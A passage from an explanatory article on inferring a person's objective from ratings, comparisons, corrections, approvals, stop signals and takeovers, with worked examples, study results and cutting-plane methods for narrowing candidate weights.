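A small drift in how one person uses the rating scale can badly distort the inferred weights. Suppose the manager rates draft A at 8.0 in the morning and, feeling more generous after lunch, rates draft B at 7.6 instead of 7.1. Solving the two equations now gives weights of about 0.48 for brevity and 0.55 for tone. The true weights are 0.6 and 0.3, so half a point of drift has made tone look more important than brevity. If the manager had compared the drafts side by side, they would have been equally generous to both and still preferred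 draft A.

### How reliable comparisons are

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, 2014) tested whether people make fewer mistakes when they compare items than when they score them. They ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each with 100 people. They randomly assigned each person either to give a number for every item or to say which of two items had the larger number. To count errors the same way for both groups, they converted the numbers into comparisons.

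| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when giving numbers | Median time comparing | Median time giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
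| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons produced fewer errors in every task. If people compared two items by scoring each and picking the higher score, the error rates should have been about the same, so Shah and colleagues conclude that people judge differently when they compare. But five of the tasks have a factual answer. The tagline and search-result tasks are closer to questions of preference, and their "errors" are disagreements between participants. The advantage of comparing was only two and five percentage points in those tasks.

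Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence about quality, because the same experts judged the same paintings in both formats. On a 0-to-1 measure of agreement between experts, rankings built from comparisons scored 0.795 and those built from ratings 0.697. The advantage remained when the team used the same number of judgements for both formats. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) reports a similar gap for computer-generated gestures, with a reliability of 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings.

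How often people agree on a comparison depends heavily on how close the options are. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people chose which of two captions fitted an image better, and any two of them agreed 95% of the time on average. However, the captions in most pairs were about two points or more apart on a five-point scale. People agree less when the work is harder to grade. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

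The same person may also answer differently when asked again. When Zhao and colleagues repeated pairs within the experiment, the experts gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people judged 75 pairs of AI responses again after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% if they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% if they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but it suggests that answers about close pairs should carry little weight.

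### How long each answer takes

Comparisons can take longer than ratings because the person has to inspect two outcomes. In a user study for *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, 20 people spent half an hour on each format, judging clips one or two seconds long. They gave about 14 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute, so each comparison took about 60% longer. Even though the ratings had only two levels, a comparison could reveal no more than a rating.

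In other studies, comparing was quicker than rating or took about as long. In the small survey for *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people judging the beauty of abstract art took 25.3 seconds per rating and 13.9 seconds per comparison. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of collecting judgements with 360 people. Choosing between two text summaries took about as long as rating one, but choosing between two colour-adjusted images was quicker than rating one.

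Shah and colleagues report times for whole tasks, and the comparison version presented the same items in pairs. If each item appeared in only one pair, people gave half as many answers when comparing as when rating. For the ten taglines, each rating would then have taken about 34 seconds and each comparison about 50, although for city distances a comparison would still have been quicker than a rating.

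In the art survey, a rating took 1.8 times as long as a comparison, so it has to carry at least 1.8 times as much information to be worth the extra time. Under the counting bound, that requires at least 2^1.8, or about 3.5, levels that the person can use reliably. At those speeds, 67 comparisons would take about 16 minutes and 24 seven-level ratings about 10. If the person could use only three levels reliably, the minimum of 42 ratings would take about 18 minutes. These figures assume error-free answers, and noise can change which format is better.

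The number of comparisons can also grow quickly when there is no short list of features to learn. In Zhao and colleagues' study, each expert rated 50 paintings and compared 612 pairs of them. The ratings took about 7 hours in total, and the comparisons took about 108. Fewer pairs would probably have been enough, since a trial with an AI model's judgements produced nearly the same ranking from a smaller sample.

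### What directions ask of people

A person giving a direction needs to inspect only one outcome but must know what would improve it. The manager might see at once that one report is more persuasive than another without knowing what to change in the weaker one. Giving a direction also requires foreseeing side effects. If the manager asks for a shorter report without realising that it will lose detail, the assistant may overestimate the weight the manager gives to brevity.

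*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) tested directions given in words, such as "move farther from the stove". Ten people taught a robot arm to take a spoon from a wall without passing over a pan. They either watched one motion and typed a correction, or watched two and chose the better one. Each person used both methods for 20 rounds, and half of them started with each. Corrections took 11.3% less time per round, including the typing, and people gave higher ratings to the motions the robot learned from them. But eight of the ten found comparisons convenient, while only six said the same of corrections. Response times also varied more for corrections.

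The person's choice of what to correct also carries information. Yang and colleagues assume that someone who mentions the stove probably thinks moving away from it would help more than any other correction. Each of the other possible corrections therefore gives another inequality. Ten features that can each go up or down allow 20 possible corrections, which lowers the counting bound for our ten weights from 67 answers to 16. But the person has to pick the most valuable improvement, which is harder than naming one that helps. The robot also had to learn in advance what the words meant, from 321 recorded motions paired with descriptions of how they differed.

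Yang and colleagues measured speed and satisfaction but not whether people would give the same correction twice, so there is less evidence about the reliability of directions than of ratings or comparisons. The table compares the three formats. The minimum numbers of answers are again for locating ten weights to within 1% of their range.

| | Directional correction | Comparison | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
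| What one error-free answer gives | A linear inequality | A linear inequality | A linear equation, if exact |
| Fewest answers | 67 if each is a choice of two directions, 16 if a choice of 20 | 67 | 24 with seven reliable levels, 10 if exact |
| What the person inspects | One outcome | Two outcomes | One outcome |
| What the person has to know | Which change would be an improvement | Which outcome is better | What each level means |
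| Common source of error | Unforeseen side effects | Options that are close in value | Scales that differ between people or drift over time |

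## Reading approvals and stop signals

Approvals and stop signals can take even less effort than comparisons, because the person looks at one outcome and answers "yes", "no" or "stop". But the answer's meaning depends on how good an outcome has to be for the person to approve it, or on what they thought would happen if they didn't say "stop", and they leave this unstated.

### Approval as a threshold

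The simplest model of approval gives the person a threshold, c:

yes: value ≥ c

no: value < c

If the threshold never moves and we know nothing about the form of the objective, even unlimited answers only sort the outcomes into two groups. Suppose a manager approves 60 reports out of 100. Each of the 60 is better than each of the other 40, so we know the order of 2,400 of the 4,950 possible pairs. Asking the manager again doesn't tell us the order of any more pairs, so we never learn which approved report is best.

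A linear objective gets around this. In the running example, approving a report means that

accuracy + t1 × brevity + t2 × tone − c ≥ 0

This is a linear inequality like those from comparisons, with the threshold as one more unknown. If the manager approves draft A and rejects draft B, the threshold cancels out and we learn that A is better than B, which means 2 t1 > t2.

Reports that the manager only just accepts are the most informative. Suppose one has accuracy 7 and no brevity or tone, so c is 7. Another has accuracy 4 and brevity 5. Five units of brevity therefore make up for three of accuracy, and t1 is 0.6. If a report with accuracy 4 and tone 10 is also borderline, t2 is 0.3. The assistant can now rank two reports that the manager would approve equally readily. However, the precise evidence comes only from borderline reports, so ranking excellent ones assumes the same weights apply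 well above the threshold.

Approvals can measure value without a linear form if the asker can move the threshold. The assistant might ask whether the manager would wait 50 minutes for a report, then raise or lower the figure depending on the answer. Suppose the report is worth a wait of 60 minutes and the possible range is 0 to 100. Halving the range each time gives questions that start at 50, 75, 62.5 and 56.25. After seven answers, the value must lie between 59.4 and 60.2 minutes, a range less than 1% as wide as the original. By the counting bound, no other series of yes-or-no questions could guarantee this precision in fewer answers. The manager has to compare the report with each figure but never has to supply one.

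### When the standard drifts

People's standards can change as they get used to better work. Jeon and colleagues point to studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. They therefore interpret a reward as

value of what the robot did ≥ value of what the person expected

As the robot improves, the person expects more, and behaviour that once earned a reward may earn a punishment.

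A learner that assumes a fixed threshold can draw a false conclusion when the threshold changes. In the rating example, the manager's true weights of 0.6 and 0.3 make draft A worth 8.0 and draft B worth 7.1. On Monday the manager's threshold is 7, and they approve B. By Friday it has risen to 8.5, and they reject A. The learner concludes that B is better than A, which would require t2 to be more than twice t1, so it rules out the true weights.

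One remedy is to treat each session's threshold as a separate unknown and combine a yes with a no only if both come from the same session. Another is to occasionally show the manager an old report again. If they now reject a report they approved last month, their standard has probably risen.

### Training language models on approvals

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains a language model on answers that people have marked as desirable or undesirable. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. According to their prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and tend to feel losses more strongly than gains.

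KTO gives each answer a reward based on how much training has changed its probability:

reward = ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

The reference point z is the average reward of the answers that the model currently produces. Training then tries to increase

σ(b × (reward − z)) for a desirable answer

σ(b × (z − reward)) for an undesirable answer

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model and b is a positive constant. An approval therefore works like a noisy comparison between one answer and the model's average answer. The reference point moves during training, but it follows the model and is not an estimate of anyone's actual standard.

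The logistic curve flattens at both ends, so answers far from the reference point have little effect on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that this limits the damage from wrong labels, but can also keep the model from learning from difficult examples that matter.

They compared KTO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on comparisons. KTO did as well or better on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one test on the same data, the model trained with KTO solved 53.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 40.0% for the one trained with DPO. In another, KTO did better even after they discarded 90% of the desirable answers and gave more weight to the rest.

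However, the team derived these labels from existing comparisons instead of collecting real approvals. They marked the winner of each pair as desirable and the loser as undesirable. A good answer that lost to a better one was therefore marked undesirable, even though a rater with a fixed threshold would have approved it. The results show that training can work without pairs, but they don't show how consistently people apply a standard.

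Real approvals could also show that every answer to a prompt is poor, provided the person applies the same standard to every prompt. Comparisons between those answers cannot show this, because they would not change if every answer became worse by the same amount.

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when the feedback is already yes or no, especially if one answer is much more common. They expect DPO to do better when comparisons are consistent and contain few mistakes. Other researchers have since applied KTO to image generators (*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, 2024) and built on it to make reasoning models more factual (*MR-Align*, 2025). Developers also train models on pass-or-fail rewards from automatic checks, which involve no human approval.

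### Three readings of a stop signal

A stop signal is harder to interpret than an approval because it could be about the present or the future. Suppose the assistant plans to shorten a report with four cuts. Each cut adds a unit of brevity but loses more accuracy than the last. The manager presses "stop" after two cuts.

| Cuts made | Accuracy | Brevity | Value, ignoring tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
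| 1 | 5.8 | 1 | 5.8 + t1 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 2 | 5.5 + 2 t1 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 3 | 5.0 + 3 t1 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 4 | 4.2 + 4 t1 |

The manager may have stopped the assistant because the report had become unacceptable, or because they thought stopping then was better than continuing for any number of cuts. They may also have seen only two options, "off" or letting the assistant finish, and preferred "off". Each reading gives different inequalities involving V(2), the value after two cuts.

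| Meaning of the stop | What the stop implies | What each earlier silence implies | Possible t1 | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report is unacceptable | V(2) < c | The current report is worth at least c | Below 0.25 | No cuts or one |
| Halting is better than continuing | V(2) ≥ V(3) and V(2) ≥ V(4) | Some later report is at least as good as the current one | 0.3 to 0.5 | Two cuts |
| "Off" is better than letting the assistant finish | V(2) ≥ V(4) | The finished report is at least as good as the current one | 0.53 to 0.65 | Three cuts |

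The three ranges for t1 do not overlap, so an assistant that chooses the wrong reading will rule out the manager's true weight and aim for the wrong report. For example, if the manager stopped because the report had become unacceptable, the assistant should restore at least one of the cuts.

The last row is Jeon and colleagues' reading of an off switch, in which "off" means that the robot stays where it is for the remaining time. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the probability of pressing the switch is

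P(off) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (value of off − value of carrying on)))

where b measures how consistent the person is.

The result depends on which options the person has in mind. If the manager realises they could let the assistant make one more cut and then stop it, "off" must be better than that option too, which gives the same result as the middle row. Jeon and colleagues also suggest learning from the kind of feedback a person chooses, which they call a "meta-choice". Suppose the manager could just as easily have pressed "undo the last cut". Choosing "stop" instead implies that V(2) ≥ V(1), so t1 is at least 0.3, which rules out the reading in which the report had become unacceptable.

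### What silence reveals

Every moment without a stop is also evidence, but it is weaker because stepping in takes effort. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, assume that a person takes over from a robot when their own action would be better than the one they expect from the robot by more than the effort, k:

taking over: value of own action − value of the robot's expected action > k

silence: value of own action − value of the robot's expected action ≤ k

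Silence therefore means only that any improvement is not worth the trouble, not that the robot is doing the best thing. Both inequalities also depend on what the person expects the robot to do, and that expectation may be wrong. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's example, someone is more likely to step in when a robot moves quickly towards a glass jar than towards a plastic one, because a collision with the glass would matter more.

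A learner can infer too much from a long silence. Suppose carrying on is better than stopping by 3 units, and b is 1 in the off-switch formula. The person would press "off" by mistake in about 5% of choices. If they made an independent choice every second, they would go a full minute without pressing it only about 5% of the time. A learner that treated a quiet minute as 60 such choices would therefore conclude that carrying on was better by much more than 3 units.

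Inattention weakens the evidence further. Suppose the manager has a 50% chance of watching and always stops a bad report they see. Silence is then half as likely for a bad report as for a good one, so it halves the odds that the report is bad. If the manager has left the room, another hour of silence provides no more evidence.

### Inverse optimal stopping

Optimal stopping is the mathematics of when to end a process, such as when to sell an asset or replace a machine. It is best to stop when

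value of stopping now ≥ gain from one more step + expected value of choosing well afterwards

Inverse optimal stopping infers a person's objective from their decisions to stop. It assumes the person weighs stopping against continuing, as in the middle row of the table above.

Kuchko (2025), in *DO-IQS*, points out that many objectives can explain the same stops, but under all of them it is best to stop in the same set of situations. In the report example, every t1 between 0.3 and 0.5 leads to a stop after two cuts. Knowing this range is enough to reproduce the manager's decision, but not to predict whether they would still stop if the third cut lost only 0.4 units of accuracy.

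Extra knowledge can narrow the objective further. Kruse and Strack (2014), in *An inverse optimal stopping problem for diffusion processes*, study a randomly moving quantity whose payoff is known except for an added payment that depends only on time. They ask when some payment could make a given stopping rule optimal. Under certain regularity conditions, such a payment exists only if the rule stops as soon as the quantity reaches some level, which may change over time, and the payment is then unique.

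Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), consider someone who gathers evidence before making a decision, such as a doctor ordering tests. The learner sees the decisions in several environments where the costs of the final decision differ. They give inequalities that have a solution exactly when the decisions are consistent with optimal stopping. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains that the method needs at least two environments and gives a set of possible costs rather than a single answer.

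Learning from stops is hard in practice because they are rare. If 100 runs each last 50 steps and end in a stop, there are 4,900 decisions to continue and only 100 to stop. Kuchko adds artificial stops close to the real ones and gives them less weight. Adding them substantially improved the results, including on real machine-failure data. However, an algorithm had calculated the best stopping times for the simulated runs, and Kuchko placed the stops for the machine data at or just before each failure. The tests therefore didn't include people who react late or lose concentration.

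### Learning from people who take over

People supervising a robot often take the controls instead of just stopping it. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, trained a small self-driving car from such takeovers. They assumed that the supervisor leaves the car alone while its driving is good enough and takes over when it isn't. Each run then gives three kinds of inequality:

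- While the supervisor stays silent, the cost of the car's actions is at most a threshold.
- Just before a takeover, the cost is above the threshold.
- During a takeover, the supervisor's action costs less than any alternative.

To allow for the supervisor's reaction time, the team marked the car's last 15 steps before a takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad. They chose 15 because the car planned that many steps ahead, a span usually much longer than the reaction time.

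The car learned to take a right turn without collisions after 1,120 steps, of which the supervisor drove 311. A method that copied only the supervisor's driving during takeovers needed 560 steps, of which the supervisor drove 223, but its final driving was about 60% jerkier. Using silence therefore made the driving smoother but did not speed up learning. Copying complete demonstrations had not worked after 1,680 steps. Spencer and colleagues also prove that, if the cost functions are simple enough, emergency stops alone can teach a policy that is nearly as good as possible at avoiding further stops.

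In their simulations, a supervisor who took over too readily kept the car out of situations it could have learned from, while one who rarely took over gave it too little guidance. In another simulation, an inconsistent supervisor limited how well the car could ever drive.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested their effort-based model on a robot arm that had to fit a block through a matching hole. The arm succeeded 80% of the time after four rounds of training, each with three supervised attempts. In a study with ten people, the model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier takeovers. But the model is based only on the current moment, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait to see whether the robot recovers before taking over.

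Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found evidence that people do judge a longer stretch of behaviour. Eight people supervised simulated robots for 24 runs, or about 200,000 steps. The quality of the robot's current action was almost the same whether or not people took over. What differed was recent progress. People tended to step in when

value now − value a few steps ago < a minimum amount of progress

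In the report example, if the manager looks back one cut and stops when the value has fallen, t1 must be between 0.2 and 0.3, which differs from the earlier answers. The range is the same if the manager wanted to stop after one cut but reacted one cut late.

The supervisors' corrections were also worse than the best available actions, so Teegavarapu and colleagues treat the corrections as hints about what to try, not as examples to copy. Their method gives the robot a bonus for actions taken during a takeover, but prevents the bonus from raising the value of whatever led to the takeover. In tests on real robots, supervised by only one person, the method raised success rates by 10–50% and reduced human effort by almost 30% compared with other methods.

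### Stops that come late, early or for another reason

A stop can also be a response to everything that has happened so far. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) models an observer who becomes more likely to end a run as unseen penalties add up. Someone who silences a phone after the tenth notification may not have minded the tenth any more than the first. A learner that attributes the stop only to the last event will overestimate that event's penalty and miss the penalties from earlier ones.

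Some delay is unavoidable because mistakes aren't always visible at once, even to an attentive person. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examines 1,403 errors by AI agents working on websites, documents and spreadsheets. It records when each error began, when an observer could have recognised it, and whether the agent recovered without help. A quick stop may interrupt an agent that was about to correct itself.

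People may also be slower to step in than automated supervisors. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), people and language models watched a student's reasoning and could interrupt. People interrupted in 74% of cases, on average about three quarters of the way through, while the language models interrupted in 94%, about a quarter of the way through. A learner that learned what silence means from simulated supervisors could therefore misread silence from people.

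Over-cautious stops can reflect a person's beliefs about risk as well as their objective. Suppose carrying on gains 1 unit without an accident and loses H units with one, while stopping gives 0. If the person thinks an accident has a 10% chance, stopping shows only that H is greater than 9. A learner that assumes the person thinks the chance is 1% will conclude that H is greater than 99. The person may have overestimated the danger, but the learner will infer that they care about accidents far more than they do.

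Sometimes a person interrupts a system without having any complaint about it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) studies users who interrupt a web agent to add to a request, revise it or withdraw it. If someone cancels a hotel search because their trip is off, the agent should stop searching, but the cancellation is no reason to change its estimate of which hotels they like.

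## Narrowing the objective with cutting planes

Comparisons, directional corrections and approvals can all rule out the weights on one side of a line or plane. How quickly the candidate set shrinks depends on where those planes fall. Mathematicians have worked on the same problem in optimisation since the 1960s, and they call their solutions cutting-plane methods. Boyd, in *Localization and Cutting-Plane Methods*, a set of lecture slides, gives the general procedure:

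1. Start with a candidate set that contains the true weights.
2. Pick a point near its centre.
3. Get an answer whose boundary passes through that point.
4. Discard the side that the answer rules out.
5. Repeat until the set is small enough.

With one unknown weight, this means repeatedly halving a range, as in the questions about how long the manager would wait for a report. With two or more unknown weights, a cut through the central point can tilt in any direction, and some directions rule out more of the possible weights than others.

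### Cutting up the square

In the running example, the manager's first answer cut the square along its diagonal, through the centre at (0.5, 0.5). The centroid of the remaining triangle, the point on which a cardboard copy would balance, is (2/3, 1/3). To cut through the centroid, the assistant can offer one more unit of brevity in exchange for 2/3 of a unit of accuracy. If the manager accepts, t1 is greater than 2/3 and 5/9 of the triangle remains. The manager's true weights are 0.6 and 0.3, so they refuse, and 4/9 of the triangle remains.

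The table continues for two more answers, with each cut passing through the centroid of whatever is left.

| Centroid (t1, t2) | Choice offered | Manager prefers | Share of the square left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50) | A unit of brevity or a unit of tone | Brevity | 50% |
| (0.67, 0.33) | A unit of brevity or 0.67 units of accuracy | Accuracy | 22% |
| (0.44, 0.22) | A unit of tone or 0.22 units of accuracy | Tone | 9.9% |
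| (0.52, 0.37) | A unit of brevity or 0.52 units of accuracy | Brevity | 5.5% |

Four perfect halvings would have left 6.25% of the area, so the manager's answers removed slightly more than four halvings would have. The centroid of the remaining area is about (0.60, 0.41). If the assistant used the centroid as its estimate, it would be right about brevity and 0.11 too high on tone.

The assistant could have split the triangle evenly with its second question by offering 0.71 units of accuracy. It can make an even split whenever it writes the question itself, because it then controls the tilt of the cut. The centroid matters more when somebody else chooses the tilt, as with directional corrections, because the learner then needs a point through which any cut removes a substantial share of the region.

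### What a cut through the centroid guarantees

The candidate set is always convex, because each answer slices it with a flat plane. For convex shapes, Grünbaum, in *Partitions of Mass-Distributions and of Convex Bodies by Hyperplanes* (1960), proved that any plane through the centroid leaves at least this share of the volume on each side:

(r / (r + 1))^r

where r is the number of dimensions, here the number of unknown weights. The share is 1/2 for one weight, 4/9 for two and about 0.39 for ten. It never falls below 1/e, or about 37%. One answer therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the candidate set, however many weights there are and however the cut is tilted.

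The worst case is a cone cut through its centroid, parallel to its base. The centroid lies 1/(r + 1) of the way up from the base, so the piece above the cut is a smaller cone with r/(r + 1) of the height. It is scaled by the same factor in all r dimensions, which gives the formula. A triangle is a two-dimensional cone, and the line t1 = 2/3 is parallel to one of its sides, so the assistant's second question was the worst case for two weights.

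A cut that leaves 63% of the set makes about two thirds as much progress as a perfect halving, so the centroid rule needs at most about 1.5 times as many answers. In Boyd's version, if the set starts inside a ball of radius R and the acceptable points include a ball of radius ρ, the method needs at most 1.51 r log2(R/ρ) answers.

### What each centre costs to compute

Boyd remarks that finding the centroid is much harder than the optimisation problem the method is supposed to solve, because almost every answer adds a new face to the set. One alternative is to estimate the centroid. *An Improved Cutting Plane Method for Convex Optimization* (2020) describes a version that does this with a random walk. *From Cutting Planes Algorithms to Compression Schemes and Active Learning* (2015) extends Grünbaum's theorem to approximate centroids, so a small error in the estimate does not remove the guarantee.

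Another option is to use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the candidate set, which standard software can find efficiently. Boyd gives a guarantee that each answer leaves at most 1 − 1/r of the volume, where r is the number of weights. That formula can't be right for very small r. With one weight, it implies that a single answer leaves nothing. With two, it implies that at most half remains, but the largest ellipse inside a triangle is centred on the centroid, and a cut through that point can leave 5/9 of the area.

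With many weights, the formula overstates how many answers the method needs. In the formula, the number of answers grows with the square of r, but *A Faster Cutting Plane Method and its Implications* (2015) reports that for the inscribed-ellipsoid method it grows in proportion to r, which is the best possible rate.

The ellipsoid method surrounds the candidate set with an ellipsoid instead of tracking the set's exact shape. At each step, it cuts the ellipsoid through its centre and draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the half that remains. The next centre is easy to compute, but Boyd notes that the new ellipsoid also includes points that previous answers had ruled out. In two dimensions, the smallest ellipse that covers half a disc has 77% of the disc's area, so more than half of the area the answer removed comes back. The losses get worse in higher dimensions. In r dimensions, each step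 shrinks the volume only by a factor of e^(1/(2r)), according to *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of optimisation research. The method is famous because Leonid Khachiyan used it in 1979 to prove that computers can solve linear programming problems in polynomial time.

The table shows the guarantees for ten weights. The third column gives the number of answers that would shrink the volume to that of a box with 1% of the original width in every dimension. The counting bound for the same reduction is 67.

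| Central point | Most that one answer can leave | Answers guaranteed to be enough | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 63% of the candidate set | 101 | Impractical to do exactly, but sampling can approximate it |
| Centre of the largest inscribed ellipsoid | 90% of the candidate set, by Boyd's formula | 438 | One convex optimisation problem per answer |
| Centre of a surrounding ellipsoid | 95% of the ellipsoid | More than 920 | About r² arithmetic operations per answer |

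Another option is the centre of the largest ball inside the set. It is quick to find, but there is no guarantee of how much volume each cut will remove, and the centre moves if the units of a feature change, for example from pages to words when measuring brevity. *Convex Optimization* (2014) describes a method by Pravin Vaidya that needs nearly as few answers as the centroid and keeps the computation manageable.

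Hundreds of extra steps can be acceptable if a computer supplies the answers and each step needs little calculation. But when a person takes half a minute over each answer, it makes sense to use more computation to reduce the number of answers needed. The inscribed ellipsoid and the approximate centroid are therefore better suited to learning from people than the ellipsoid method.

### Learning from directional corrections

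Jin and colleagues use the inscribed ellipsoid to learn a robot's cost function from directional corrections. The robot plans the motion that would be best if its current estimate of the weights were right. A person watches and, at some moment, corrects the robot in some direction, for example by pressing an arrow key. The robot turns the correction into an inequality, cuts the candidate set, moves its estimate to the centre of the new ellipsoid and plans again. One part of the cost, such as the final distance from the goal, has a fixed weight, which sets the scale as accuracy does for the manager.

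A correction only has to point in a direction where the true cost slopes downward, which means it must be within 90 degrees of the direction of fastest improvement. To allow for mistakes, Jin and colleagues also let the robot average several corrections before making a cut, so that only the average has to meet this condition.

The boundary of each cut passes exactly through the current guess. The boundary consists of all weights for which the cost has zero slope in the direction of the correction. The guess is one of them because the robot's motion minimizes the guessed cost, so that cost has zero slope in every direction. The true weights give a negative slope in the direction of the correction, so they lie strictly on one side.

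The report-writing assistant can work the same way. Suppose that shortening a report by x units adds x units of brevity and costs x²/2 units of accuracy. The slope of the value is t1 − x. An assistant that guesses t1 = 2/3 will shorten the report by 2/3 of a unit, which makes the slope zero under that guess. The manager's true weight is 0.6, so the true slope is slightly negative and they say "longer". The assistant concludes that t1 is less than 2/3, which is the same cut as the second row of the earlier table. This time nobody had to design a question, because the manager reacted to the assistant's best attempt.

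The drawback is that the manager chooses the tilt of the cut. If tone works the same way as brevity, the manager could have asked for a cooler tone instead, and the cut would have been t2 < 1/3. Both lines pass through the guess, so if the guess were near a corner of the candidate set, some corrections would remove almost nothing. The robot therefore keeps its guess near the centre.

Jin and colleagues use Boyd's formula to limit the number of corrections. If every weight lies between −R and R, the candidate set starts with a volume of at most (2R)^r. They stop when it has shrunk to (2ε)^r, the volume of a box with sides of 2ε. After k corrections, at most (1 − 1/r)^k of the original volume remains, so the process ends within

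K = r log(R/ε) / (−log(1 − 1/r))

corrections. With r = 4, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, K is 55. The centroid's guarantee would reduce that to 35, and counting alone gives a minimum of 23. In the simulation that used these numbers, the weights could range only from 0 to 5, so the starting box was half as wide as the formula allows for. Using its actual volume brings the limit down from 55 to 45.

### Results from simulations and people

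In the first simulation, a pendulum learned to swing upright using a cost function with four unknown weights. Another used a two-jointed arm and five unknown weights, for which the formula allows 83 corrections. In both, a program generated each correction by choosing a random moment in the motion and reporting the sign of the true cost function's slope there. The robot's guesses converged on the true weights, as expected when every correction is right.

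Jin and colleagues also compared their cutting-plane method with an earlier one that uses the size of each correction. With large corrections, the earlier method learned quickly but became unstable near the best motion because the corrections overshot. With small corrections, it was stable but slow. The large corrections were only about 1.6 times the size of the small ones. In the same test, the cutting-plane method took about 10 corrections to find the best motion and about 20 to find the true weights.

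The team then asked 17 volunteers to use a keyboard to teach two simulated robots, an arm and a quadrotor drone. The arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, and the quadrotor had to fly through a gate and land. The robots had no information about the obstacle or the gate. Each person played five rounds of each game with each method, in an order that varied between people. A round failed if the arm had not succeeded after 20 corrections, or the quadrotor after 15.

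| | Direction only | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|
| Arm: successful rounds | 97.65% | 80.00% |
| Arm: corrections per successful round | 3.66 | 11.21 |
| Quadrotor: successful rounds | 94% | 82% |
| Quadrotor: corrections per successful round | 3.27 | 12.20 |

The reduction in corrections is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for higher success rates is weaker, with a p-value of about 0.03 in each game. All the volunteers came from one engineering college, 16 of the 17 were men, and 12 had a background in robotics or a related field.

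The baseline also limits what we can conclude, because the two methods differ in their algorithms as well as their feedback. The earlier method inferred the size of a correction from how long the person held down a key, which is a crude way to express a force. It then updated its weights in small steps towards the corrected motion instead of cutting a candidate set. Throwing away the size of a correction cannot add information, so the advantage must come from using the direction better, ignoring unreliable sizes, or both. The study did not test comparisons or ratings.

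Three or four corrections were enough to find a good motion but not to recover the objective. For the quadrotor's seven weights, which could be as large as 8, the formula with ε = 0.1 allows 199 corrections. In one successful round that Jin and colleagues describe in detail, the person taught the robot to get through the gate, but three of the seven weight estimates ended where they had started, at the middle of their ranges.

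### When a small candidate set still allows a large error

The limit K applies to the volume of the candidate set. Jin and colleagues suggest also using ε to indicate how far the guess is from the true weights, but a set can have a tiny volume and still be very long.

Suppose the assistant stops when the area of the candidate set falls to 0.04, which is the area of a square with sides of 0.2. It starts with the full square, and the manager comments only on length. Each "shorter" or "longer" halves the range for t1. After five corrections that range is 1/32, and the candidate set is a strip with an area of about 0.03. The assistant stops, although t2 could still be anything from 0 to 1. Its guess for tone is still 0.5, so it would give up 0.4 units of accuracy for a unit of tone that the manager values at only 0.3.

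The problem gets worse with more weights. In the pendulum example, the method stops at a volume of 0.2^4, or 0.0016. If three of the weights were known to within a range of about 0.07, the volume would be that small even if the fourth could be anywhere from 0 to 5.

The simulated corrections came at random moments, which tilted the cuts in many directions and made long slivers less likely, but a person may keep correcting the same fault. A learner can detect a sliver by calculating the largest and smallest values each weight can still take, which requires two linear programs per weight. These ranges are a safer basis than volume for deciding when to stop.

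### Learning a safety constraint

A later version of the method has a guarantee that does not depend on treating volume as distance. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses directional corrections to learn a safety constraint. In model predictive control (MPC), a robot repeatedly plans a short way ahead and takes the first step of the plan. The robot already knows its task, such as reaching a target, but has to learn which motions the person considers safe. It scores each planned motion with g, a weighted sum of features, and treats the motion as safe if g is negative.

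The robot minimises

task cost − γ ln(−g)

where γ is a small positive number. The second term grows without limit as g approaches zero, so it pushes the plan away from the boundary of the safe region.

Each correction then provides two inequalities. The first is that the correction points towards a lower total cost under the person's own idea of safety. As before, its boundary passes through the current guess. The second is that the robot's current plan is still safe, because people normally correct a robot before it does something dangerous. If the person reacts too late, this second cut will teach the robot that an unsafe plan was safe.

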